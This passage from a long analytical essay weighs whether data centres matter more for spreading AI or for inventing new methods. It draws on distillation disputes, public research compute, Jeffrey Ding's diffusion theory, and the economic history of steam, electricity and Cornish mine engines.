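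Sources disagree about how much Chinese models have gained from distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work said it was only one factor, along with better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. The Next Web reported in September 2026 that US security agencies had accused six companies, including DeepSeek, of the practice. DeepSeek has said that it did not deliberately train V3's base model on other models' answers, but that the web pages it collected contained text written by OpenAI's models.

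The documents Reuters reviewed suggest that distillation is more than a minor academic habit, but they don't show how much of the progress it caused. Distillation also can't account for all of DeepSeek's savings, because copying a chatbot's answers doesn't teach an engineer how to compress a model's memory or hide the delays from slow connections. It could explain some of the ability that DeepSeek got for its $5.6 million, in which case part of the real cost was what an American company had spent on compute for the model being copied.

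The borrowing goes both ways. Hsiao (2026) reports in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* that prominent American developers now build products on Chinese open models.

### Companies that bet on research

Investors have begun to fund alternatives to scaling. Hooker's company, Adaption Labs, raised $50 million in February 2026, about a tenth of what Bengio and colleagues estimate it costs to train one leading model. Kahn (2026) reports in *Former Cohere exec Sara Hooker has raised $50 million* that the money was for hiring researchers, engineers and designers. Adaption wants models that keep learning without expensive retraining. One of its methods leaves the main model's parameters unchanged and uses the question to choose among small, separately trained add-on models. The approach still needs compute, but Hooker expects a dollar spent on inference to achieve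 much more than one spent on training.

Sutskever gave no breakdown of how SSI would spend its $3 billion, but he defended the company's prospects by explaining how much research compute the money would buy. Compute therefore seems to be a large part of what SSI's investors are paying for, even though its founder thinks ideas are scarcer.

Among the newer companies, Kahn names Core Automation, founded by the former OpenAI researcher Jerry Tworek, and Ineffable Intelligence, founded by David Silver, who worked on AlphaGo at Google DeepMind. Both hope to go beyond training a model once on fixed data, as do Sutton and Javed at Oak Lab. By late 2026 the founders had left large labs and raised money, but they had given outsiders little evidence that their methods would beat the established ones. Most of these companies were less than a year old, so it is too early to tell from this whether they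 will succeed.

DeepSeek has the best record of the companies that started with less compute, and it is working hard to get more. This may be because a small lab can find a good method with modest resources but needs far larger ones to take advantage of it.

### Public compute for researchers

University researchers can rarely raise money on this scale. In a passage quoted by Dubach, Hooker writes that the growth in necessary compute "marginalized academia from meaningfully participating in AI progress." Hooker (2026), in *Adaption Labs — Gradient-Free Continual Learning*, suggests that automating the choice of training settings could let more people do frontier research, though they would still need access to good data and models.

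Frey's remedies mostly concern competition. He told Info-Tech Research Group he wasn't convinced that aggressive antitrust action against companies such as Google would transform much. He would rather stop large firms from buying promising start-ups to shut them down, and make it easier for young companies to stay independent. He adds in his IMF essay that agreements barring employees from joining competitors slow the spread of practical knowledge.

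Governments can also give researchers computing time directly. The US National Science Foundation and other agencies began piloting the National AI Research Resource in January 2024, using government supercomputers and contributions from companies including Nvidia and Microsoft. Researchers apply with a project and receive time on a machine, cloud credits or access to models. Britain's AI Research Resource includes Dawn, a supercomputer in Cambridge, and Isambard-AI in Bristol, which has 5,448 Nvidia chips and opened fully in 2025. The British government plans to expand the whole resource twentyfold by 2030.

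More computers could help even if the problem is a shortage of ideas. Sutskever claims that testing an idea takes some compute, though well short of the largest amount available, and many academics have less than that. Isambard-AI's chips are at least as fast as the H800, and one team using the whole machine could in principle get V3's 2.8 million chip-hours in about three weeks.

Many teams share these machines, and most of them aren't looking for new ways to train AI. NAIRR had supported several hundred projects by late 2025, many of them applying AI to fields such as medicine or climate science, or teaching students to use it. Those may be good uses of public money, but counts of projects and students don't show whether the pilot has led to better learning algorithms. A programme could test this by reserving large blocks of computing time for unusual training methods, assigning the blocks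 by lottery among credible proposals, and comparing what the winners and losers discover.

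## The case that data centres matter mainly for spreading AI

Most teams on public AI computers are there to use AI, and the same is presumably true of nearly everyone who sends questions to a commercial data centre. This fits the view that data centres are valuable mainly because they let more people use existing AI.

The best-developed theory behind this view is about why some countries overtake others when technology changes, not about data centres. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University's Elliott School, argues that the countries that gain most are those that spread a general-purpose technology through their whole economy, even if someone else invented it.

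### Dominating an industry or spreading a technology

According to an IMF book review (2024), Ding argues against "leading sector" theory, which the historian Paul Kennedy helped to popularise. In this theory, a new technology creates a fast-growing industry, and the country that dominates that industry early captures most of the profits and pulls ahead. A government that believed this would fund elite research and try to keep its best inventions from rivals.

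Ding said in the China Leadership Monitor's *CLM Insights Interview with Jeffrey Ding* that one country can hardly monopolise all the inventions in a field as broad as electricity or computing. A country gains when the technology makes its many ordinary businesses more productive. If a country doubles productivity in a new industry that makes up 2% of its economy, total output rises by about 2%. A technology that raises productivity by only 10% across 60% of the economy adds about 6%.

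Japan led in semiconductors and consumer electronics in the 1980s. The Foundation for American Innovation's *From Laboratory to Hegemony* explains Ding's account, in which the United States gained more from computers because it used them more widely.

The two theories also differ on timing. Leading-sector theorists expect the payoff early, while the industry is new and growing fastest. In a 2023 ChinaTalk interview, *GPTs and the Rise and Fall of Great Powers* (GPTs here are general-purpose technologies), Ding said that major advances had often taken four or five decades to spread and have their full effect. Firms have to find uses for the technology, reorganise their work and train people. AI may need less time than electricity did, since WIPO's *How do new technologies diffuse?* finds that newer technologies spread faster. Ding's comparison between countries could still hold, because one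 country could spread AI much faster than another.

This argument depends on AI being a general-purpose technology. Ding's test is whether it improves other industries more than they improve it. For instance, AI can predict when an electric car will need maintenance, but better electric cars do little for AI. He also said on *AI and the Global Battle for Tech Supremacy* (2024), a podcast from the Economic Innovation Group, that patents citing machine-learning patents come from a wider range of fields than patents citing biotechnology ones. He admits that such forecasts can be wrong, and that people once expected as much of nanotechnology. He told The Wire China that for some technologies, such as new drugs, being first may matter most.

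### Ordinary engineers

In a passage quoted by EIG, Ding writes that when the aim is wide adoption, it is "ordinary engineers, not heroic inventors, who matter most." The example he gave the bank UBS was an engineer who can take an open-source model, train it a little further on an industry's data, and show how it would fit into a particular company's work. Ding cares much more about how many people can do this reasonably well than about how good the best of them are.

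He stresses engineering because engineers turn scattered tricks into standard procedures. Once a procedure exists for adapting a language model, a less skilled person can follow it, which makes adoption cheaper for a small firm that could never hire a leading researcher.

Ding's evidence on AI skills is weaker than his theory. He counted the universities with at least one researcher who had published at a leading AI conference in 2020–21, and found 159 in the United States and 29 in China. He chose this low bar to estimate how many universities can train an average AI engineer. But a conference paper is a sign of research, and a college could teach people to adapt existing models well without publishing anything. The count is also several years old.

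### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reach a similar conclusion about the pace of change in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. By "normal" they mean that people should expect AI to spread and affect society in much the same way as other powerful technologies, such as electricity. They draw on Ding's work and on older research on how innovations spread.

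They divide the process into four stages: new methods and capabilities, products, early adoption, and adaptation. In his World Bank slides on *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan gives large language models as an example of a new capability and an AI code editor as a product built on them. Early adoption begins when individuals use the editor to make simple apps. Adaptation happens when people and organisations change how they work, and may also require new laws.

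Each stage has its own obstacles, so progress at one doesn't necessarily speed up the next. Users learn new habits slowly but fairly predictably. Institutions are less predictable. Air traffic control, for example, still relies on mid-20th-century technology even though the drawbacks are obvious. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect AI's effects to arrive gradually even if its capabilities keep improving quickly.

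Their first stage, invention, includes both methods and capabilities. According to Jotwell, a journal that reviews legal scholarship, they would count the next version of a language model as an invention. If a company trains that model in a new data centre, using an old method and more chips, the data centre has contributed to invention in their sense. Anyone using their framework to argue that data centres belong to diffusion therefore has to separate methods from capabilities.

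Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that "deployment is not diffusion." A company can offer a new model to hundreds of millions of people overnight, but many will ignore it. Almost a year after ChatGPT got its "thinking" models, fewer than 1% of users tried them on a given day. Most potential users of AI already have the device they need, whereas in the 1990s people had to wait for computers and internet connections to get cheaper before they could go online. Narayanan and Kapoor think removing this delay has probably made diffusion only slightly faster.

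That is a problem for the view that data centres matter for spreading AI, because they add capacity to deploy models, and on this account deployment is already the quick part of the process.

### From using AI to building data centres

No single author seems to make the whole argument that data centres matter mainly for diffusion, but different people have supplied the parts.

The argument starts with inference, the computation a model performs each time it is used. The Modern War Institute, part of the US military academy at West Point, points out that an AI system in operation needs inference continuously, long after its developer has finished training it. Some inference can run on a phone or laptop, but the largest models need a data centre.

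The argument also depends on whether serving many users takes computing capacity that inventing a method does not. Lennart Heim, a researcher who studies AI chips, made a similar point in ChinaTalk's *AI Geopolitics in the Age of Test-Time Compute*. He thought a Chinese company could probably still get the roughly 20,000 chips needed to train a competitive model, despite US export controls. He was less sure that China would have enough chips to run such models for large numbers of people. The Transformer's inventors, by contrast, never needed more than 64 chips for an experiment.

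Running a language model takes about two operations per parameter for each token, a third of what training takes. DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token, so a token takes about 7.4 × 10¹⁰ operations. Suppose 100 million people each have the model process 10,000 tokens a day, or a few long conversations. Serving them for 45 days would take roughly as much computation as the whole final training run. Twice as many users would need twice as much computation, but DeepSeek had to invent its way of saving memory only once.

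The way ideas spread also supports this argument. The Modern War Institute notes that other Chinese labs built on DeepSeek's innovations within months. It argues that if nobody can keep a good method to themselves, the advantage goes to whoever has the infrastructure and people to use it. In RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), Heim expected Chinese models to match American ones that year, but thought America's much larger stock of chips would matter a great deal for transforming its economy. He also thought those chips would help America keep its technological lead, so he saw them as useful for more than serving customers.

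These premises make it likely that most AI computing goes to using AI, and Deloitte forecast that inference would take about two-thirds of it in 2026. But the premises don't show that extra capacity does more for use than for invention. If a new data centre had 100,000 chips and 90,000 of them served customers, the 10,000 left for researchers would still be more than 150 times as many as the Transformer's inventors used in any experiment. One successful idea tested on those 10,000 chips might be worth more than everything the other 90,000 do, or the researchers might find nothing.

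Companies can also move chips from serving customers to research. Ding told UBS there was a real risk that many of today's very large data centres would not pay off soon for the companies building them, although he expected broad productivity gains eventually. If too few customers turn up, the extra chips do not help spread AI, and their owner may well give them to its research team.

A fair test would compare a world with the extra data centres to one without them, and estimate how many fewer people and firms would use AI productively in the second and how much later new methods would arrive. Weighing these effects against each other would still require deciding how many additional users are worth as much as a new method, and the premises about inference don't help with that decision.

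### How much "mainly" claims

The easiest claim to defend is that AI can't spread widely without data centres. This is close to true by definition for models too large to run anywhere else. Cheaper chips and smaller models could weaken the claim. Deloitte describes a view that inference will move to devices outside the big data centres, though it forecasts that most of the work will stay on expensive chips. But data centres can be necessary without being in short supply. Offices also need electricity to use AI, but few would adopt it faster if they had more electricity.

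The claim that data centres do more for diffusion than for innovation is harder to defend. In December 2024, Ding told EIG that the main objection he met in the US national security community was the possibility of a "fast takeoff", in which AI systems build better AI systems and progress suddenly speeds up. If that happened, chips would in effect do the work of researchers, and an extra data centre might contribute more to innovation than to diffusion.

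Ding replied that AI would still take a long time to spread, because people would have to monitor and deploy these systems and firms would have to reorganise. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly think that the main obstacles lie outside the AI systems, though they accept that they are more likely to be wrong if AI starts improving itself in this way. These are good reasons to expect AI to spread slowly, but they may weaken the case for data centres as a means of spreading it. If firms can absorb AI only slowly while chips can speed up research, an extra chip may do more good in research than in spreading AI.

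None of these authors says that data centres add nothing to innovation, and that claim would be very hard to defend, since labs test new methods in them. Diffusion can also lead to inventions. Ding stresses that the industries that adopted computers had to develop complementary innovations of their own.

### Skills before buildings

Ding's theory may even weaken the case for data centres as a way to spread AI, because he puts skills and institutions first. He told EIG that the more important part of America's CHIPS and Science Act, a 2022 law best known for subsidising chip factories, was its money for scientific and technical education. The factories got far more money, and sooner. Ding partly blamed lobbying, because no concentrated interest group campaigns for slightly better technical education for everyone. He would also give more support to community colleges and to internships that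 universities and companies fund jointly.

The same reasoning seems to apply to data centres as to chip factories. A small manufacturer won't benefit much from another data centre if it has no one who can connect a model to its records.

Adoption of AI may also lead companies to build data centres. Ding told UBS that Chinese AI labs invest much less than American ones partly because they have less money and can't buy the best chips. He said perhaps the most important reason is that Chinese companies are less willing to pay for language models. If so, a data centre is partly a sign that people already want to use AI, and building one where they don't might achieve very little.

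A defender of data centres can point out that Ding considers infrastructure as well as skills. He told ChinaTalk that electric utilities with central generating stations had made electricity available for all its different uses. He also asked how governments could improve access to compute for a wide range of universities and for small and medium-sized businesses, and complained that plans for a national research cloud had concentrated on top universities. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks skills are enough, but it doesn't show that the world has too few data centres, because a small business could get access through a voucher for computing time at an existing one.

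Ding's criticism of export controls lends a little more support to the view that data centres matter mainly for spreading AI. He told the China Leadership Monitor that US limits on selling advanced AI chips to China reflect leading-sector thinking, in which the aim is to monopolise innovation. But he also told EIG that effective controls could hold back China's overall economic growth. That would be hard to explain unless chips matter well beyond the labs that invent new models. Heim's doubts about whether China could serve its users also support this view.

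### Buying inference from abroad

Even if users need data centres, these needn't be in the same country. A law firm can send questions to a foreign company's servers and get answers back within seconds. Frey told the World Economic Forum that emerging economies could benefit from AI without being at the technological frontier, because AI lowers the barriers to skilled work. He compared it to satellite navigation, which made a taxi driver's knowledge of every street less valuable and let new companies enter the market. Machine translation could likewise help people who don't speak English sell services abroad.

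Resultsense (2025), summarising a Microsoft report, cites Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, which led the world in AI adoption without building frontier models. It says they also did so without hosting massive data centres, but Singapore has long been one of Asia's main data-centre hubs, and the Emirates are building one of the world's largest AI campuses. The two countries are therefore better evidence that AI can spread widely in a country that doesn't invent the leading models than that it can do so without large data centres.

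One reason to build data centres locally is to reduce delay. Ivo Ivanov, the chief executive of the internet exchange company DE-CIX, told IT Brief UK that training favours large central sites, while inference often has to be near the user. His company sells fast connections, so he has a commercial interest in saying this, but distance does add delay. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a signal takes at least a tenth of a second to reach a data centre 10,000 kilometres away and return. Someone waiting several seconds for a chatbot's answer won't notice, but a factory machine that has to react quickly might fail. Delay is therefore a good reason to put some inference close to industrial users, but not to move ordinary office work.

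Dependence on a foreign supplier is probably the more serious worry. Frey said the United States was showing much less interest in letting its technology flow freely, and that countries used to adopting foreign inventions would have to develop more of their own. A local data centre gives only partial protection, because its owner may still need American chips and the best models may belong to an American company.

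Inference bought from abroad also has to run in a data centre. If a billion more people start using AI, someone has to run the models for them. Importing inference is therefore a strong objection to the idea that each country needs its own data centres, but it does little to weaken the claim that the world as a whole needs them to spread AI.

For a national government, the choice depends a good deal on local conditions. The World Bank's *Digital Progress and Trends Report 2025* (2025) says that well-planned local data centres can bring growth, jobs and more control over digital services. They also need affordable, reliable energy and a lot of local demand, and they can strain the electricity grid and raise land prices. The World Bank lists a lack of cloud computing expertise among the barriers to using compute, and a new data centre wouldn't fix that. A country with expensive electricity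 and few customers would probably do better to buy inference and train people to use it, if it can find a supplier it trusts.

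## What the industrial revolutions show about invention and its spread

Ding and Frey both base their arguments on the industrial revolutions. Ding thinks countries gain most from spreading a technology, while Frey thinks AI still lacks a breakthrough comparable to James Watt's steam engine. Steam and electricity are the best-documented general-purpose technologies, and economic historians estimate that each took decades to begin raising output, though for different reasons.

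### Steam

Thomas Newcomen's engine, which began pumping water out of a coal mine near Dudley in 1712, filled a cylinder with steam and then sprayed in cold water. The steam condensed and left a partial vacuum, so the air outside pushed the piston down. But the spray also cooled the cylinder, which the next charge of steam had to reheat. Watt's separate condenser, which he thought of in 1765 and patented in 1769, condensed the steam in another vessel so the cylinder stayed hot. *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (Crafts, 2004) reports that Newcomen engines burned about 30 pounds of coal per horsepower per hour, and Watt's burned 12.5.

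James Watt couldn't sell his steam engine straight away because nobody could bore a large cylinder accurately enough to keep the steam in. The ironmaster John Wilkinson built a machine that could do it in 1774, and the first commercial Watt engines were running by 1776. The lack of suitable hardware delayed Watt's engine by about ten years, much as it later delayed neural networks until GPUs were available.

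Parliament extended Watt's steam engine patent until 1800. In that year Britain had 35,000 horsepower of steam power and 120,000 of water power. Steam caught up only in 1830, when each supplied 165,000 horsepower. By 1870 steam supplied nine times as much as water.

Nicholas Crafts, an economic historian, estimated how much all this added to the growth of output per worker. His method, growth accounting, counts two effects. Workers produce more when they have more steam power to use, and the whole economy saves money when each unit of power gets cheaper. For steam engines in mines and factories, the sum is roughly

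yearly contribution = s × g + (yearly saving ÷ GDP) ÷ n

Here s is the share of national income that goes to the engines' owners, g is the yearly growth in steam power per worker, and n is the number of years. Between 1870 and 1910, s was 2.2% and g was 3.9%, which gives about 0.09% a year. In 1900 prices, the yearly cost of one horsepower fell from £7.90 to £4.00 over the same period. Multiplying the £3.90 saving by the 9.66 million horsepower in use gives £37.7 million, or 1.84% of GDP. Spread over 40 years, that adds 0.05% a year, for a total of 0.14%.

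Crafts made similar estimates for railways and steamships:

| Period | Engines in mines and factories | Railways | Steamships | Total (% a year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 | – | – | 0.01 |
| 1800–30 | 0.02 | – | – | 0.02 |
| 1830–50 | 0.04 | 0.16 | negligible | 0.20 |
| 1850–70 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.03 | 0.41 |
| 1870–1910 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.31 |

Compounded, these figures mean that steam raised output per worker by about 1% between 1760 and 1830, and by about 28% between 1830 and 1910. Its contribution peaked roughly a century after Watt's invention. Even at that peak, steam added less to annual productivity growth than the 0.68% a year that information technology added in America between 1974 and 1990, when many economists complained that computers had achieved nothing.

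The steam engine was still unfinished during the long delay in its adoption, so slow diffusion alone doesn't explain the delay. A horsepower of steam in a Lancashire textile mill cost about £20 a year in both 1800 and 1830. Watt's engines used low-pressure steam. High-pressure steam can push the piston much harder and then go on expanding after the valve closes, which gets more work out of the same coal, but it needs a boiler that won't burst. Mill owners began to find high-pressure engines worth buying only after the Lancashire boiler was invented in the early 1840s. Engineers put much more effort into these engines after 1850, when the new theory of heat explained why they worked so well.

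Watt's condenser cut the coal use of steam engines by a factor of 2.4, and later engineers cut it by a further factor of about 6. An engine needed about 5 pounds of coal per horsepower per hour by the middle of the 19th century, and about 2 by the early 20th. A mill's yearly cost per horsepower fell to £8 in 1870 and £4 in 1910.

Steamships show how an improvement of this kind could create a new use. Early ones had to carry so much coal on long voyages that they had little room for cargo. In 1870 a steamship could make money on voyages of up to about 3,500 miles, but by the 1890s more efficient engines and lighter steel hulls had made steam practical all the way from Britain to the Far East.

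Crafts's figures give only limited support to the argument by some economists, notably Michele Boldrin and David Levine, that Watt's patent held back better engines. If the patent had been the main obstacle, mill owners' costs should have fallen soon after it expired in 1800, but they did not fall for more than 30 years.

Growth accounting can't show how much poorer Britain would have been without steam. Crafts calls this a much harder question, because investors would have put their money into something else, perhaps canals and better water wheels. His totals also leave out steam's contribution to invention in other industries. He thinks this contribution was small before 1850, since inventors had originally developed all the major textile machines for other kinds of power. It may have mattered more later. Rosenberg and Trajtenberg, in *A General Purpose Technology at Work*, studied the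 Corliss engine, an efficient American design whose better valves gave a smoother flow of power. Water power had tied factories to places with suitable rivers and hills, and steam let them move to cities.

### Electricity

By the late 1980s American companies had bought many computers, but productivity growth was still poor. In *The Dynamo & the Computer*, the economic historian Paul David (1990) thought an observer in 1900 could have said the same of electricity. He noted that electric motors provided less than 5% of the power driving American factory machinery in 1899, almost two decades after Thomas Edison's first power stations. Their share reached half around 1920 and, according to Devine (1983) in *From Shafts to Wires*, about 78% by 1929. The main gains in manufacturing productivity came in the 1920s.

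Electric motors were good enough for many factories by the 1890s, so most of the later delay was due to the factories themselves. In the steam-powered factories Devine describes, a single engine turned iron or steel shafts, usually three inches thick, that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Leather belts connected the shafts to the machines, so the machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. All the shafts turned all day, even if only a few machines were in use, and a breakdown could stop a whole room or the entire factory.

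At first, factory owners replaced the steam engine with an electric motor and left everything else alone. In a textile mill at Taftville, Connecticut, one motor drove 1,200 looms, which was convenient because the electricity came from a dam upriver. Owners then adopted "group drive", in which several smaller motors each turned a short shaft for a group of machines. Finally, "unit drive" gave every machine its own motor.

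A factory without shafts to hold up could have lighter walls and a single storey. Managers could arrange the machines in the order the work passed between them and alter one section without shutting down the rest. David and Wright (2003), in *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges*, found that materials moved through such a factory faster and more reliably, so the same equipment produced more.

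According to Devine, American manufacturers produced 64% more in 1929 than in 1919, with 5% fewer hours of labour and only 8% more capital. Over the previous 30 years, output per unit of capital had fallen by more than a third, partly because companies using group drive often added motors to a factory while keeping the old equipment. Electrification may therefore have lowered measured productivity for a time.

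Owners waited a long time to rebuild, partly because many had steam or water-powered factories that still worked, and it made no sense to scrap them. New electric factories appeared first in fast-growing industries, such as tobacco and metal goods, that needed new buildings anyway. Few architects and engineers knew how to design an electric factory, and they had less reason to pay to learn because they couldn't keep the knowledge to themselves.

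Electricity was also expensive. David and Wright date the real momentum of electrification to 1914–17, when regional utilities with large power stations and long transmission lines cut their prices substantially. This is probably the best historical support for the idea that big central facilities help spread a technology. A small manufacturer could buy power without owning a generator, just as a small firm can now use a language model without owning an AI chip.

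Cheap power doesn't explain the whole surge, though. David linked about half of the acceleration in the 1920s to the spread of electric motors. David and Wright also point to real wages, which after 1920 were 50 to 70% higher than a decade earlier, partly because war and then new laws had ended mass immigration from Europe. Higher wages gave employers a strong reason to get more out of each worker just as the new factories made it possible. Productivity growth sped up in 13 of 14 manufacturing industry groups, which suggests such broad causes rather than a few lucky inventions.

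The electrical case therefore fits the diffusion argument better than steam does, although unit drive and the single-storey factory were also new ideas that someone had to work out.

David warned against taking the comparison with computers too literally. When a factory building wears out, its owner has a good opportunity to redesign it. A company's records and office routines don't wear out in the same way, so the company could put off reorganising them around a computer for a very long time.

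On the other hand, the delays seem to be getting shorter. Crafts puts the wait for a major effect on growth at about 80 years for steam and 40 for electricity, and thinks information technology was faster than either. Kishtainy (2025), in *A New Industrial Revolution?*, expects AI to continue the pattern. Three technologies are not many to draw a trend from, but faster technical improvement is a plausible reason for one. Crafts observes that the age of steam had no equivalent of Moore's law. The cost of a horsepower took 150 years to fall about eightfold, which would take about six years at the pace of Moore's law.

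### Ding's three cases

Ding's British case begins with puddling, a process Henry Cort developed in the 1780s that made wrought iron cheap and plentiful. In Stanford HAI's *What Previous Industrial Revolutions Can Reveal about the U.S.-China Race for AI* (2022), Ding said that iron goods never made up a large share of British exports or brought in big monopoly profits. The main effect on growth came after about 1815, once cheap iron had led to precision machine-making and to iron machinery in many other industries.

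That is good evidence that an invention's largest benefits can arrive 30 years later and outside the industry that produced it. It is weaker evidence that a country can leave the inventing to others, since Britain also invented puddling and much of the machinery.

The American case, from 1870 to 1914, is more useful for separating invention from its spread. Britain, France and Germany were stronger in science, and Ding says they had developed very sophisticated machine tools. The United States used such tools more widely to make standardised, interchangeable parts, so that workers could assemble a product without filing each piece to fit. Ding attributes this to engineering education. Britain trained too few mechanical engineers, while Germany trained plenty but taught them theory and didn't connect them well to industry. The Morrill Act of 1862 gave American states land to fund colleges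 that taught practical subjects, including the "mechanical arts".

The third case, from about 1960 to 2000, is Japan's failure to overtake the United States despite its success in electronics. Ding argues that American universities established computer science as a separate subject sooner and trained more software engineers, which helped a wider range of American companies use computers.

Japan's experience counts against the theory that a country wins by dominating one new industry. But the United States had invented the microprocessor and the internet, so this is another case in which the country that spread the technology best had invented much of it. Japan's stagnation has other possible causes, including the collapse of its property and share prices in the early 1990s and an ageing population.

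Older historical research gives some reasons to doubt the American case. In *The Origins of American Industrial Success* (1990), Gavin Wright found that American manufactured exports relied heavily on the country's minerals and other natural resources, and increasingly so in the decades up to the 1920s. Good engineers helped to find and use those minerals, so this doesn't rule out Ding's explanation, but it makes the engineers' contribution hard to measure. In *From the American System to Mass Production* (1984), David Hounshell showed that well-known American manufacturers such as Singer, the sewing-machine company, went on fitting parts by hand long after people credited them with making interchangeable ones. Interchangeable parts may therefore have spread too late to explain much of America's early growth.

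Political scientists have raised a different objection. Drezner's contribution to the review roundtable *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025) is titled "An Apolitical Theory of Great-Power Transitions". Politics affects which country comes out ahead. The two world wars, for example, did far more damage to Britain and Germany than to the United States.

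Ding also chose his technologies with hindsight. He picked iron machinery for the first industrial revolution and interchangeable manufacture for the second. These are sensible choices given how long steam and electricity took to have large economic effects, but few people in 1780 or 1880 could have made them. David and Wright worry that scholars have named so many general-purpose technologies that the idea may be "getting out of hand." A researcher with a long list can usually find one that spread at the right time in the right country. A harder test of the theory would be to fix the list in advance and count the technologies that spread widely without changing any country's position.

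### Macroinventions and cheap coal

Joel Mokyr, an economic historian who shared the 2025 Nobel prize in economics, gives invention a larger role. In *The Lever of Riches* (1990) he distinguished macroinventions, which are radical new ideas with little precedent, from microinventions, which are small improvements to existing techniques. He accepted that microinventions produce most productivity gains, but argued that people eventually run out of worthwhile improvements to an old technique and that progress then depends on another macroinvention.

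Newcomen's engine fits this account quite well. For its first 50 years it did little except pump water, and Crafts's figures for steam begin almost at zero. Yet all the later engines descended from it. A technology's yearly contribution to growth shows when people benefited, but not how much they owed to the original idea. Likewise, the invention of the Transformer in 2017 would still be important if its largest economic effects came in the 2040s.

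Mokyr's distinction is less helpful for deciding what to fund, because macroinventions are much easier to recognise in hindsight. In 1712 a reasonable person might have seen Newcomen's engine as just a pump that burned an unusual amount of coal.

Robert Allen, another economic historian, argued in *The British Industrial Revolution in Global Perspective* (2009) that people made these inventions in Britain because labour there was expensive and coal was cheap, which made it profitable to invent machines that used coal and capital to save labour. Newcomen's engine wasted a huge amount of coal, which hardly mattered at a coal mine.

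Allen also calculated the return on the spinning jenny, a machine that let one person spin many threads at once. Buying one earned about 38% a year in England and 2.5% in France, and lost money in India. At those returns, even a clever French inventor had little reason to spend years developing one.

Other historians dispute the wage estimates behind this calculation. Jane Humphries and Benjamin Schneider found in 2019 that women who spun by hand earned much less than Allen had assumed, which would make the jenny less profitable. Mokyr objects more broadly that prices may affect which problems people work on, but don't explain why some people have the knowledge to solve them.

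Allen's account gives some support to the view that abundant compute leads to breakthroughs. Cheap coal made it worth developing an engine that burned a lot of it, and Sutton similarly thinks that cheap computation rewards methods that use a lot of it. In both cases the low price seems to have influenced what inventors worked on and made their failures affordable. But low prices weren't enough to produce the inventions, since other places had cheap coal for centuries without developing steam engines.

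### How Cornish mines improved the steam engine

Expensive coal in Cornwall helped to improve the steam engine, even if cheap coal had helped to produce it. Cornwall had no coal of its own, and its deep copper and tin mines needed constant pumping. While Watt's patent lasted, the mines paid him and his partner Matthew Boulton a fee based on the coal his engines saved. Relations were bad and included a long fight over patents. After 1800 Boulton and Watt's engineers left the county, and the engines there got worse for a while.

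In 1811 a group of mine managers agreed to publish the performance of their engines every month, in what became *Lean's Engine Reporter*. The reports gave each engine's "duty" (the pounds of water it could raise one foot with a bushel of coal) and some details of its design. An engineer planning a new engine could see which features the best engines shared, copy them and try a small change. The next reports showed whether the change had helped.

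The average duty rose from about 20 million foot-pounds per bushel of coal in the mid-1810s to over 60 million by the early 1840s. One horsepower-hour is 1.98 million foot-pounds, and a Cornish bushel weighed 94 pounds, so coal use fell from about 9 pounds per horsepower-hour to about 3. Much of the improvement came from high-pressure steam, which Richard Trevithick and Arthur Woolf had introduced in Cornwall and other engineers then refined step by step.

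Alessandro Nuvolari, who has studied these records in detail, considers Cornwall an example of "collective invention", in which competing companies share technical knowledge. He argues in *Collective invention during the British Industrial Revolution* that such arrangements were a crucial source of innovation in early industrialisation and that historians have paid too much attention to patents. The Cornish mines had unusually good reasons to share. They couldn't take customers from each other by pumping water more cheaply, because the price of copper didn't depend on any single mine. Many investors owned shares in several mines and gained when all of them improved. Engineers moved from mine to mine, and good results in the *Reporter* advertised their skill.

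The experience of the Cornish mines is hard to fit into any theory that puts invention first and diffusion afterwards. The mines were using a technology more than a century old, and they improved it, mainly in ways that suited their own needs, because they used it so heavily and measured the results. The improved engines spread slowly, and Crafts writes that Cornish engines made up only 5 to 10% of Britain's steam power. By the early 1830s their improvements were saving about £84,300 worth of coal a year, a tiny sum in the national economy. Lancashire mill owners didn't adopt the Cornish design because they had cheap coal, needed very steady power and would have had to pay more for the engine.

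AI companies also learn from the people who use their models, but they share much less of what they learn than the Cornish engineers did. Public benchmarks are a bit like the published duty figures, since they let everyone see which model did best. But the leading American companies rarely publish the design and training details that would let a competitor work out why. DeepSeek's papers are closer to the Cornish practice because they include more of these details.

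### Engines, power stations or railways

An AI chip is perhaps most like a steam engine, because it turns electricity into calculations and newer chips do this more efficiently. A data centre that serves customers is more like a power station, because it puts expensive machines in one place and sells their output over a network. If the comparison holds, cheaper inference could help small firms a great deal once they have reorganised their work.

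Railways are a more hopeful comparison for the companies now building data centres. Britain built its main lines quickly, and by 1855 its railways were worth 30% of GDP. The same share of American GDP today would be over $9 trillion, about three times Bloomberg's count of large technology companies' long-term commitments. Railways also affected growth much sooner than factory engines did, probably in part because a mill owner could send cloth by train without rebuilding the mill. If people can use AI in the same way, by handing it whole tasks, the long delays of electrification may be a poor guide to how soon AI will affect growth.

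All three comparisons leave out research. AI companies test new training methods on the same kinds of chips that serve their customers, whereas railway companies didn't use their track to discover a better kind of transport, and engineers mostly didn't use power stations to invent better generators. The closest historical parallel is probably the Cornish mine, where an engine that pumped water also served as an experiment, though even there people designed every change.

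AI could also become a tool for research in general. Crafts argued in a later article in the *Oxford Review of Economic Policy* that the first industrial revolution mattered less for its immediate productivity gains than for "the invention of a new method of invention", which sped up progress in the long run. He thought AI might do the same by making research more productive. If he was right, his low estimates for early steam are a poor guide to the value of early AI, because they include the gains from cheaper power but not those from better ways of inventing.

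### Chips that last five years

Railway investors lost a lot of money after the boom of the 1840s, but trains ran on many of the lines for a century or more. AI chips won't last nearly as long. Large technology companies generally assume in their accounts that servers last five or six years. In 2025, Amazon shortened its estimate for some of its servers from six years to five because AI hardware was improving quickly.

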